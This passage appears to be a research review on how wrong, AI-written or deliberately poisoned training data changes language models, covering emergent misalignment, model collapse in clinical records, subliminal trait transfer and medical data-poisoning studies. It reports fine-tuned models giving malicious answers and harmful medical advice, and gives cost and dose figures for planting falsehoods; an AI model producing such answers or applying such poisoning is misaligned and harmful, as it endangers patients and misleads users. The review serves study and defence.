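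The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that wrong advice had a similar effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Only the models fine-tuned on wrong answers became misaligned. One trained on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious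 ones, perhaps partly because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to patterns of activity inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many patterns, to compare the models before and after fine-tuning. One pattern that became more active afterwards was also strongly active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In their explanation, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give such advice, because this lowers the loss, and it strengthens that character's other traits too.

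Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers in sets of 6,000 to find out how much bad data causes misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code answers were insecure. The internal pattern was already more active at 5% wrong answers, when the model still behaved normally in tests.

In most of these experiments, a language model had written the errors on purpose. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong material written by people, including insecure code from public projects and poor solutions to maths problems. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but these models were also incoherent, and similar problems appeared after training on sound human data. Once the researchers set aside the incoherent models, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. This is the most relevant result for honest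 errors, and it is fairly reassuring. Ordinary mistakes don't usually read as if someone meant to mislead. However, the test did not include medical records or the notes of a doctor who consistently dismisses serious symptoms.

### How well the finding has held up

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 prompts and collecting more than a million responses. They compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the bad examples from that of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did so in one of the two.

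The misalignment usually appeared late in training. Seven runs on open models produced it, and in five of them Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping early, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. They conclude that emergent misalignment is preventable. But the task was to write insecure code, so a model whose training stopped early still wrote it. Someone whose records contain accidental mistakes doesn't want the model to learn those mistakes either.

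The results for medicine are also less encouraging. All 12 models became misaligned after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of what the model had learned. The test included questions about human safety, so some of the effect may be medical recklessness carrying over to a closely related subject. Seven of the 12 also became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions that is less closely related to the training material.

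Other work questions how researchers measure the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. It became misaligned on the risky advice, appeared to recover after only 40 safe examples, and then resisted a second round of risky ones. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues had reported a quick recovery in GPT-4o after about 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues did not test that model, but their result is a reason to check whether differences in length contributed to that recovery too.

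Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that the usual tests can confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave very differently. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to what a particular product will do.

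### Wrong labels that barely mattered

One experiment seems to be evidence against this. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on Amazon reviews labelled with one to five stars. They trained one version on the correct labels and another on deliberately wrong ones. The two versions scored almost the same on three other tasks, which used reviews from the shopping site Flipkart, film reviews from IMDB and school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

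| Test | Untuned model | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Correct labels, main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipkart reviews | 63.55% | 15.85% | 16.75% | 39.95% |
| IMDB reviews | 51.45% | 48.65% | 48.80% | 69.05% |
| GSM8K maths | 9.78% | 3.34% | 4.02% | 12.97% |

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the underlying structure of the reviews despite the wrong labels, but the scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. Both versions did worse than the untuned model on every task, and on IMDB, where half the reviews are positive and half negative, they did no better than chance. The model trained on Amazon reviews for the main experiment did far better on all three tasks, so something else seems to have gone wrong in this comparison. If both versions had largely failed at the tasks, label quality could hardly have made a difference. The comparison also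 leaves out the Amazon reviews, where wrong labels would be most likely to cause harm.

Even if the result is sound, it is compatible with emergent misalignment. A wrong star rating is a single wrong symbol after a review that someone else wrote. It can teach the model a false link between reviews and stars, but it contains no reckless advice for the model to imitate. The experiments also measured different things. A model can get as many maths problems right as before and still give malicious answers to open questions. Model size may also matter, since Llama 3.2 3B has about 3 billion weights, while the open models that consistently became misaligned after training on insecure code had more than 200 billion.

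If a company trains a model on records with ordinary clerical errors, the most likely harm is wrong answers on the subjects those errors concern. Wider changes in the model's behaviour become more plausible if a large share of the training answers consistently give bad advice.

### Training methods that tolerate noise

Some training methods are meant to limit the influence of wrong labels without anyone correcting them. Many change the loss so that suspicious-looking examples count for less. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, tested several such methods on named entity recognition, the task of marking names in a text, such as those of people, places and drugs. Companies increasingly have a large language model label the training text for this task, then train a smaller, cheaper model on the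 result.

The labelling model's mistakes carry over to the smaller one. The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of marked names that are right) and recall (the share of real names that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On four datasets, models trained on labels from a language model scored 9 to 17 points lower than models trained on clean labels. The language model's labelling mistakes differed between datasets. In a collection of medical texts about diseases and chemicals, about half or more of the mistakes were missed names. In one version of a Wikipedia dataset, 64% were cases where the model marked a name that wasn't there.

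Merdjanovska and colleagues' method gives each word a weight of 1 or 0, which determines whether it counts in the loss. During training, the program compares the model's current prediction for each word with the label. The word counts if the two agree, or if they disagree and the model's confidence in its prediction is above a cut-off. This is the rule in the paper's equations, though it may seem backwards because a confident disagreement could well mean that the label is wrong. The program sets the cut-off by dividing the confidence scores into two overlapping groups, one presumably with clean labels and the other with noisy ones, and finding the score at which a word is equally likely to belong to either.

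The rule is new in that it can target one type of mistake at a time. One version ignores suspicious words only where the labels leave them unmarked, since these may be missed names, and another ignores them only where the labels mark them as names. The best version for each dataset raised average F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points over ordinary training. The largest gain for any single set of labels was 4.6 points, from 60.2 to 64.8. Older noise-tolerant losses scored within about a point of ordinary training. Applying one cut-off to all suspicious words often made results worse, lowering F1 on the medical texts from 69.6 to 64.4.

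These gains are somewhat higher than a company should expect, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best version for each dataset, and a company has to choose before it has those results. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the version for missed names when no type of mistake is clearly the most common. That version would have gained about 0.7 points on average across the four datasets, with a slight loss on one. To choose better, a company needs a small set of clean labels to find out which mistakes are common in its data. The main experiments were also limited to English and to two fairly small models that label text, so the results may not carry over to models that write answers.

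Methods of this kind are weakest against errors with a pattern, because they flag labels that conflict with what the model has learned from the rest of the data. If a model were trained on the clinic's records, its predictions would match the wrong entries on methotrexate, and the correct ones could be flagged instead.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried an ideal version, in which they used the clean labels to exclude exactly the words that were labelled wrongly. On the dataset they tested, F1 came close to the level reached with clean data. Most of the possible improvement therefore depends on knowing which labels are wrong, and the model's confidence does not identify them reliably.

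## What happens when models train on AI-written records

A hospital's AI assistant drafts radiology reports, busy doctors file most of the drafts with little checking, and the vendor trains its next model on the filed reports. If the first model tends to miss small pneumothoraces and write "no acute findings", the second learns to report such X-rays as normal. It then misses more pneumothoraces, and its reports become training data for the third.

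Hospitals already use generative AI in clinical work, which is the first step towards models training on AI-written records. According to *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, 31.5% of US hospitals used it this way in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it soon. The paper doesn't measure how often doctors file AI drafts unchecked, or how many of those drafts end up in training data.

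### A worked example

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. A normal distribution (bell curve) can show the basic mechanism simply because a model only has to learn its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean).

Suppose the results of a blood test follow a normal distribution. A statistician takes 50 real results and fits a curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those 50 results most probable. The best mean is the average of the sample, and the best variance is the average squared distance from it. But the sample average sits in the middle of its own sample, closer to the 50 points than the true mean usually is, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. On average it is 49/50, or 0.98, of the true variance. If the statistician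 draws 50 new results from the fitted curve and fits another curve to those, the variance shrinks by another 2% on average. After t rounds:

expected variance = 0.98^t × original variance

After 50 rounds, the variance is about 36% of the original. In the real data, about 1 result in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. A curve with the correct mean but 36% of the variance would produce a result that far from the mean about once in 1,100 draws.

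The mean drifts too, because each fit shifts it slightly at random and later fits don't correct the shift. After 50 rounds it is typically off by 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The last curve is therefore too narrow and probably centred in the wrong place.

Now suppose that 5 of the 50 results in each round are new real ones. With the original variance set at 1, and ignoring the drift of the mean, the expected variance v changes as follows:

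next v = 0.98 × (0.9v + 0.1)

It stops falling when the next v equals the current one, at 0.098/0.118, or about 83%.

| Round | Expected variance, no real data | Expected variance, one tenth real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 88% |
| 25 | 60% | 84% |
| 50 | 36% | 83% |
| 100 | 13% | 83% |

Including the drift raises the final figure to about 90%, because the real and artificial results then have different centres and the combined sample is more spread out.

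A common correction divides by 49 instead of 50 when calculating the variance, which removes the 2% loss. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that this doesn't prevent collapse. The expected variance stays constant only because a few runs with very large variances keep the average up, while the variance in any single run eventually shrinks to zero. The number of rounds this takes is roughly proportional to the sample size, so collapse would be slow with a large dataset.

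The researchers also studied a simple model that learns only how often each word occurs. A word that appears m times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−m/k) chance of surviving k rounds of training. Over four rounds, that is at least 22% for a word that appears once and more than 99% for one that appears 20 times. Common words should therefore last long after rare ones have disappeared.

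### The 2026 clinical study

The language models in the clinical contamination study, released in January 2026, lost words much faster than that. The researchers trained a first model on real records, used it to write synthetic records, and trained the next model only on those, continuing for four generations. Each new model started from the same base model, so the decline came from the data, not from training one model repeatedly. They analysed more than 800,000 synthetic data points, covering clinical notes, reports written from X-rays, and artificial X-rays.

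With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the vocabulary of generated radiology reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200. Sampling error alone can't explain such a large drop. The text-generation settings probably contributed, because they favoured likely words and excluded the least likely ones, which removes rare terms in every round.

Unusual findings and specialised terms disappeared first. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports, while pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts still did. In a mixed collection of 790 clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 464 in the first synthetic set and to 222 in the fourth. On 1,000 glaucoma notes, the vocabulary of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, instead more than tripled as irrelevant words appeared. But terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less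 frequent, a loss that measuring vocabulary size alone would have missed.

The model that wrote reports from X-rays got worse as it learned from increasingly artificial reports, even though it trained on the same 9,781 real X-rays in every generation. The share of its reports that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9%, and its average detection rate for five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when serious disease was present, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

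Pneumothorax, which the abstract lists among the vanished findings, is a doubtful example. In one analysis its detection rate fell from 82% to 30%, but in another the share of images in which the model supposedly reported it rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. In the same generation, 95.2% of reports called the image normal, so perhaps nearly every report contained a phrase such as "no pneumothorax" and the "no" was missed in the automated count. The figures for fluid around the lungs also conflict, with detection near zero in one place and stable in another. The composite safety score fell by 55% based on the underlying numbers, though the text also gives 70%.

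The artificial X-rays also became less varied. The share that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%, ages clustered around 60, and less common findings such as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) became rarer.

The researchers also describe a growing gap between confidence and accuracy. For text, they measured it with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. In one experiment, the fourth-generation model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own repetitive output and 211.5 on real reports written by doctors. Perplexity doesn't measure confidence in a diagnosis, so the false reassurance rate is better evidence of danger to patients.

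Two physicians then edited 100 discharge summaries, four versions for each of 25 patients, until they were acceptable, without knowing which generation of model had written each one. They had to change 56.8% of the text from a model trained on real summaries, 65.4% after one round of synthetic training, and an average of 87.6% in the two later generations. The first model's summaries were therefore already poor, and the first synthetic round made a fairly small difference.

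The physicians in the experiment noticed the problems and rewrote most of the text, and the researchers didn't test hurried review or train a new model on the corrected summaries. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the paper concludes, that human review fails in practice because the text stays fluent while its medical value collapses. Careful correction could considerably weaken the loop in which models train on AI-written records.

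### The three remedies

The researchers tried adding real data, generating more synthetic data, and filtering. The table shows the fourth-generation results for GPT-2 on radiology reports. The model trained only on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.4.

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 |
| Synthetic reports only, rising to 25,000 | 346.6 |
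| 25% real, unfiltered | 8.19 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.09 |
| 50% real | 6.81 |
| 75% real | 6.21 |

Using just 25% real data prevented most of the rise in perplexity but didn't restore variety. Models trained with 25% real data used a vocabulary of 43 words, compared with 62 for those trained on synthetic reports alone. For artificial X-rays, 25% real data did not reduce the distortion in patients' ages, and 75% reduced it by about a quarter. The researchers suggest that at least 50% to 75% of the data may need to be real.

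More synthetic data certainly didn't help. The higher perplexity in the second row may overstate the harm, though, because the results varied widely (the 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209).

The filter kept the synthetic reports most like real ones and favoured unusual real reports. With 25% real data, it raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 but hardly changed the perplexity. It worked better for images, where it improved quality by 40% and nearly matched the result for 50% real data. Such a filter needs records known to be written by people, which will be harder to collect if hospitals don't mark AI drafts.

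### Replacing old data or adding to it

The clinical study used the same basic design as the original work on model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each model on the output of the one before. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed, causing defects that the researchers called irreversible.

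In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers don't discard all their old data each time they train a new model. They trained small language models on children's stories and found that the error on test stories rose with every round when each synthetic set replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and all later sets. Models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic sets still got worse, though more slowly, so the size of the dataset alone doesn't explain the difference.

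They also proved a version of this for linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If each round's new data replaces the old, each round adds a similar amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the new data is added to the old, the error added in round i shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds follow.

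Bounded error can still be serious. In one experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. In medical images, the lost detail might be a small fracture. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on all the accumulated synthetic data does worse than one trained only on real data.

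Both sides can accept that training on synthetic data alone leads to collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls inevitable. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which regularly adding new real data prevents it. How much real data is needed depends on the model. One tenth was enough to stabilise the bell curve, but in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models, the type used to generate images, kept accumulating errors with one tenth fresh data. Some researchers also define collapse more strictly, so that a model counts as collapsed if it stops improving. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can cause this, though it is a much milder failure than writing the same report for every patient.

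Accumulation is the more realistic assumption for medical and legal records. Hospitals keep old notes, and law firms keep old contracts and court filings, so the human-written originals remain alongside the AI drafts. New records also contain some real information, such as laboratory results and doctors' corrections. The four-generation figures from the clinical study are therefore better read as a worst case than as a forecast.

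But a company may not train on the whole archive. It has good reason to prefer recent records, because medical practice and law change. If most of those records are AI drafts, the company comes close to replacing its older data with AI text, even though it still has the old files. An archive also cannot help with a drug or disease that appeared after AI drafting became common, because there may never have been many human-written records of it. The share of human-written text in the training set, counted separately for new and rare subjects, matters more than the size of the archive.

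### Traits that pass through unrelated data

AI-written data can also carry a model's habits in a form that readers don't notice, an effect known as subliminal learning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it often named the teacher's.

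One explanation is that the teacher and student start with the same weights. The instruction to love cats slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for many words, including numbers. Training the student to match those numbers pushes its weights in a direction that also makes "cat" more likely. A model with different weights may need a different change to match the same numbers, so it is less likely to pick up the preference.

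Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much shared weights matter in small models (160 million weights). When the teacher and student had identical base models, the student favoured the animal more than any control student did in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, the student beat every control in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak.

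Whether a preference transfers also depends on the training method and the amount of data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. With 25,800 lists, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained with rank-1 LoRA, the lowest possible rank, did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set many times was less effective than adding new examples. These results show that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which found no transfer with full fine-tuning, went too far in concluding that the effect depended on LoRA.

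Feng and colleagues chose the training speed that produced the strongest transfer in each case, so 87% is possible but not what a typical developer should expect. The result is still a concern for specialised models, because many developers use LoRA. Penalties that keep the trained changes small also strengthened the transfer, though they might seem a sensible precaution.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context. A student trained under one system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's message) mentioned wolves in 98% of answers about its favorite animal when tested under the same prompt, but in only 1% under another. This dependence may offer little protection, since a company has good reason to use the same prompt in training and in its product.

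Other experiments use text that is more like medical notes than number lists are. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a model with a preference for tigers passed it on by paraphrasing ordinary instructions and answers, even though the researchers had told it to preserve the meaning and had filtered the results. An AI scribe that rewords a doctor's notes does something similar. Some of these transfers may be easier to explain than they seem, however. Follow-up work on a related method, described by Feng and colleagues, found that supposedly neutral text still contained subtle traces of the preference, and that people could often spot them.

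Skills can also pass from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters wrote answers to general instructions. A student with the same base model became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters after training on those answers, while a student trained on answers from a model without the letter-counting training didn't improve. A student with a different base model from the teacher's gained nothing. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the effect to models that process images, where numerical labels for an unrelated task transmitted a visual preference.

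None of these experiments used patient records or legal documents, and most of the traits were harmless preferences. A comparable risk could arise if an AI scribe had a slight bias towards one drug and its notes helped to train a prescribing assistant built on the same base model. Removing every mention of the drug might not remove the bias. Rewording the notes may not help either, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing did not reliably both block the transfer and preserve what the student was meant to learn. Using a different base model for the assistant would probably reduce the risk more, though Tang and colleagues' results suggest it wouldn't eliminate it.

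## What planted falsehoods do to a model's answers

In the simplest kind of data poisoning, the model repeats a planted falsehood to anyone who asks about the subject, without needing a trigger. Planted errors can do more harm than the same number of honest ones because they can all support the same false claim, whereas honest errors are often scattered over many subjects and contradict one another.

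### False articles in a base model's training text

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether medical misinformation could damage a base model during pretraining. The study used The Pile, a public text collection popular with developers. According to the technology news site TechSpot, The Pile contains more than 14 million references to the chosen medical topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. Most of the references come from research papers and abstracts, but a substantial share are from ordinary web pages, which anyone can write.

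GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the false articles, and OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent this. The 50,000 articles averaged 600 tokens each and cost less than $100 in total. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research team is based, mentions a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes seven models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained on clean data. For the other six, false articles on general medicine, neurosurgery or medications replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. The researchers added the articles during training rather than publishing them on the web, so the experiment did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed them.

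TechSpot describes the 0.5% and 1% doses as shares of the text on the chosen subject. The supplement lists about 5,200 or 10,500 false tokens in every batch of roughly a million, so they are shares of all the training text. The doses are therefore much larger than they sound, because only 4.5% of The Pile's documents mention any of the chosen topics, and many of those probably do so in passing. At the 1% dose, false articles may have supplied a large part of what a model learned about the chosen subject. Training must also have repeated the articles, since 1% of 31.4 billion tokens is about ten times the length of all 50,000 articles.

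To measure the harm, the researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and let it continue. Reviewers read hundreds of these passages and judged whether they could harm a patient. The poisoned models produced more harmful text on the subjects the false articles targeted. TechSpot reports that they also did so on other medical subjects.

The researchers then looked for the smallest share of planted text that would significantly increase the rate of harmful answers. In models with 4 billion weights and about 105 billion training tokens, it was 0.001%, or about a million tokens. That is 1,750 articles of average length, which would have cost less than $4 at the price the researchers paid. The same share of a collection of 10 trillion tokens would be about 170,000 articles and cost a few hundred dollars, though an attacker would still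 have to get them into the collection.

TechSpot reports that at the 0.001% dose, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. A small model trained on clean data also makes medical mistakes, so this figure doesn't show how much the poisoning increased them. A small increase is also hard to measure by reading passages. If reviewers read 500 passages from each of two models and found about 10% of them harmful, the standard error of the difference would be nearly two percentage points. The result is good evidence that a very small dose can have an effect, but weaker evidence of its size.

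The supplement describes only models that the researchers trained themselves, all far smaller than GPT-4 is believed to be. These models could continue a text but, unlike most commercial products, were not trained to follow instructions. NYU Langone's summary, however, says the researchers injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

Later fine-tuning on sound material may not remove the falsehoods. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, poisoned at a 0.1% dose, for ten passes on 16,407 medical questions and answers. They found no significant reduction in harmful answers.

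### Why the benchmarks did not reveal it

Alber and colleagues also tested the models on MedQA, PubMedQA and other medical benchmarks, along with two general tests of language and common sense. The poisoned models matched the clean ones. This is the paper's most worrying result for buyers, who often have little besides benchmark scores to judge a model by.

The form of the tests is part of the explanation. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the program picks whichever of a few fixed answers the model gives the highest probability. The researchers averaged the probabilities over every possible order of the choices, because models tend to favour certain positions. A poisoned model can rank the right choice first but still write something false when it composes a paragraph. The questions also cover all of medicine, while each set of false articles covered a limited number of terms.

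A model with 1.3 billion weights and fairly little training may do only slightly better than guessing on a medical exam. Two models close to guessing will get similar scores whatever they have learned about one drug. The medical parts of MMLU, another of the benchmarks, have fewer than 300 questions each, so their standard errors are around three points. Equal scores would be stronger evidence of hidden damage if both models did well on the exam.

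Yang and colleagues provide some of that evidence, because GPT-4o does well on these tests. They fine-tuned separate versions of the model for three tasks, and the table shows the scores of the sound and harmful versions.

| Fine-tuning task | MedQA, sound / harmful | MedMCQA, sound / harmful | PubMedQA, sound / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination advice | 81.9% / 78.9% | 73.6% / 69.9% | 64.3% / 62.3% |
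| Prescribing | 80.8% / 80.2% | 73.1% / 71.7% | 67.7% / 61.2% |
| Choice of tests | 80.2% / 81.5% | 72.4% / 72.7% | 61.6% / 64.3% |

When the topic was the choice of tests, the harmful version scored slightly higher than the sound version on all three benchmarks. When the topic was vaccination advice, it did worse. Its 3.7-point drop on MedMCQA, a large set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Benchmarks can therefore reveal some of the damage, but a buyer would need the sound version for comparison.

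### Harmful answers to real patient notes

Yang and colleagues used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients treated between 2001 and 2012. They shortened the notes to about 700 tokens each with GPT-4, then used 1,000 for fine-tuning and 200 for testing. For every note, they had a model write a sound answer and a harmful one to each of three requests: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drug to prescribe, and which tests to order. The harmful answers argued against vaccination, prescribed ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or added unnecessary scans.

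GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 99.5% of the test patients after fine-tuning on sound answers, but for only 20.4% after fine-tuning on harmful ones. The rate was also lower after harmful fine-tuning for every other model tested, including PMC-Llama, a specialised medical model. Each cell in the table gives the rate after sound fine-tuning, then the rate after harmful fine-tuning.

| Model | Recommends vaccine | Recommends dangerous drug pair | Recommends ultrasound |
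|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% / 20.4% | 0.5% / 60.2% | 49.5% / 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 77.1% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% / 12.9% | 5.5% / 94.5% | 36.3% / 100% |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 80.6% | 22.4% / 81.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 93.5% / 2.0% | 0.5% / 80.1% | 19.4% / 85.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% / 1.5% | 1.5% / 91.0% | 23.9% / 90.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 91.5% / 1.5% | 0.5% / 85.1% | 19.9% / 79.6% |
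| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% / 2.5% | 1.5% / 74.1% | 23.9% / 84.6% |

Newer or larger models were not consistently safer. Llama-3.3 70B, the newest Llama model tested, had the highest rate of dangerous prescriptions. The harmful behaviour also carried over to 200 patient summaries from published case reports, which differ from hospital notes in style and content.

For some models, the measured effect of harmful fine-tuning depends heavily on the baseline. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8% of patients, often on the ground that they were too ill. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the rate by about five percentage points compared with that original model and by 84 points compared with the version given sound fine-tuning, and only the second comparison isolates the effect of the bad answers.

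These percentages include recommendations that may have been appropriate, since some patients may have had good reasons not to be vaccinated and some may have needed an ultrasound. The researchers did find clear errors, such as recommending ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The harmful answers came with plausible reasons. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to tell harmful answers from sound ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would give about 50%, so GPT-4 probably classified nearly all the harmful answers as sound.

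### How much of the data was harmful

In the experiments in the table, the harmful training set contained only harmful answers. The figures therefore show how a model behaves when all its training examples for a task are harmful, and they don't predict what a few bad records would do in a hospital's data.

Yang and colleagues also mixed sound and harmful answers in different proportions. The models gave harmful advice more often as the share of harmful answers rose. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off when about 75% of the answers were harmful. For vaccination and ultrasound, it kept growing. The researchers conclude that complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of poisoned data than the simpler tasks in earlier research.

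Yang and colleagues had in mind an attacker who fine-tunes a model in private and then offers it to others, so nobody else sees the training data. Fendley and colleagues would call this model poisoning. A saboteur inside a hospital, by contrast, would have trouble replacing three quarters of its records unnoticed. The high rates are therefore relevant to a clinic that downloads a ready-made medical model from an unknown source, and much less so to one that trains a model on its own notes.

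### False facts and the explanations built on them

Poisoned training text can affect more of a model's answer than the false statement itself. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examined models at intervals during continued pretraining on text that contained false facts. It reports that the models first explained the false facts coherently. With much more training on the poisoned text, their language deteriorated but the false facts remained. One model with 3 billion weights still gave Marseille as the capital of France when the rest of its answer had turned into chat about planning a weekend there.

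A tester might notice the broken language of a heavily poisoned model. The earlier stage, when the model still explains its false answers fluently, is more dangerous in a product because the explanations make those answers more convincing. This raises the question of whether false explanations in the training data do more harm than false answers alone.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*. They used LoRA to fine-tune two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from the Chinese version of MedQA. They wanted to make the models worse at questions about fever without affecting performance on other questions. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 79.8% of the 183 test questions that contained the Chinese word for fever.

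The researchers first tried false answers without explanations. They took 125 fever questions and either replaced the correct answer at random or changed a disease, symptom or organ in the question, usually so that the original answer no longer fitted. Then they added 2,000 correctly answered questions on other subjects. The poisoning failed, as Qwen3-4B scored between 79.8% and 82.0% on fever after fine-tuning, at least as well as before.

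In the second attempt, another language model wrote new questions about fever, each with a wrong answer and a short argument for it. The researchers combined 125 of these with 1,300 correct questions and explanations on other subjects. Accuracy on fever fell by 8.2 percentage points (given in the paper as 8.2%) to 71.6%, which is 15 more wrong answers out of 183. Accuracy on other questions fell by about three percentage points.

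Xie and colleagues explain the difference by the number of links that each example changes. A false answer changes the link between one question and one choice, and the model's many other medical associations still lead to the right answers elsewhere. A false explanation links several medical concepts that also come up in other questions. This account is consistent with how training loss is calculated, because an explanation of around 40 Chinese characters contributes many more terms to the loss than a single letter does, so it can change the weights in more ways.

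However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. False answers made up 5.9% of the first training set and false explanations made up 8.8% of the second, a difference that the results below suggest could matter. The two sets also used different questions. Those in the first only had to contain the word "fever", sometimes as a minor detail, while those in the second were written to be about fever. A fairer test would have used the same 125 questions with and without the false explanations.

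| False examples | Correct examples | Share false | Fever questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | – | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| 0 | 1,300 | 0% | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| 63 | 1,300 | 4.6% | 77.6% | 80.0% |
| 125 | 1,300 | 8.8% | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| 250 | 1,300 | 16.1% | 73.2% | 74.2% |
| 500 | 1,300 | 27.8% | 66.1% | 71.1% |
| 125 | 2,600 | 4.6% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| 250 | 2,600 | 8.8% | 72.7% | 76.7% |

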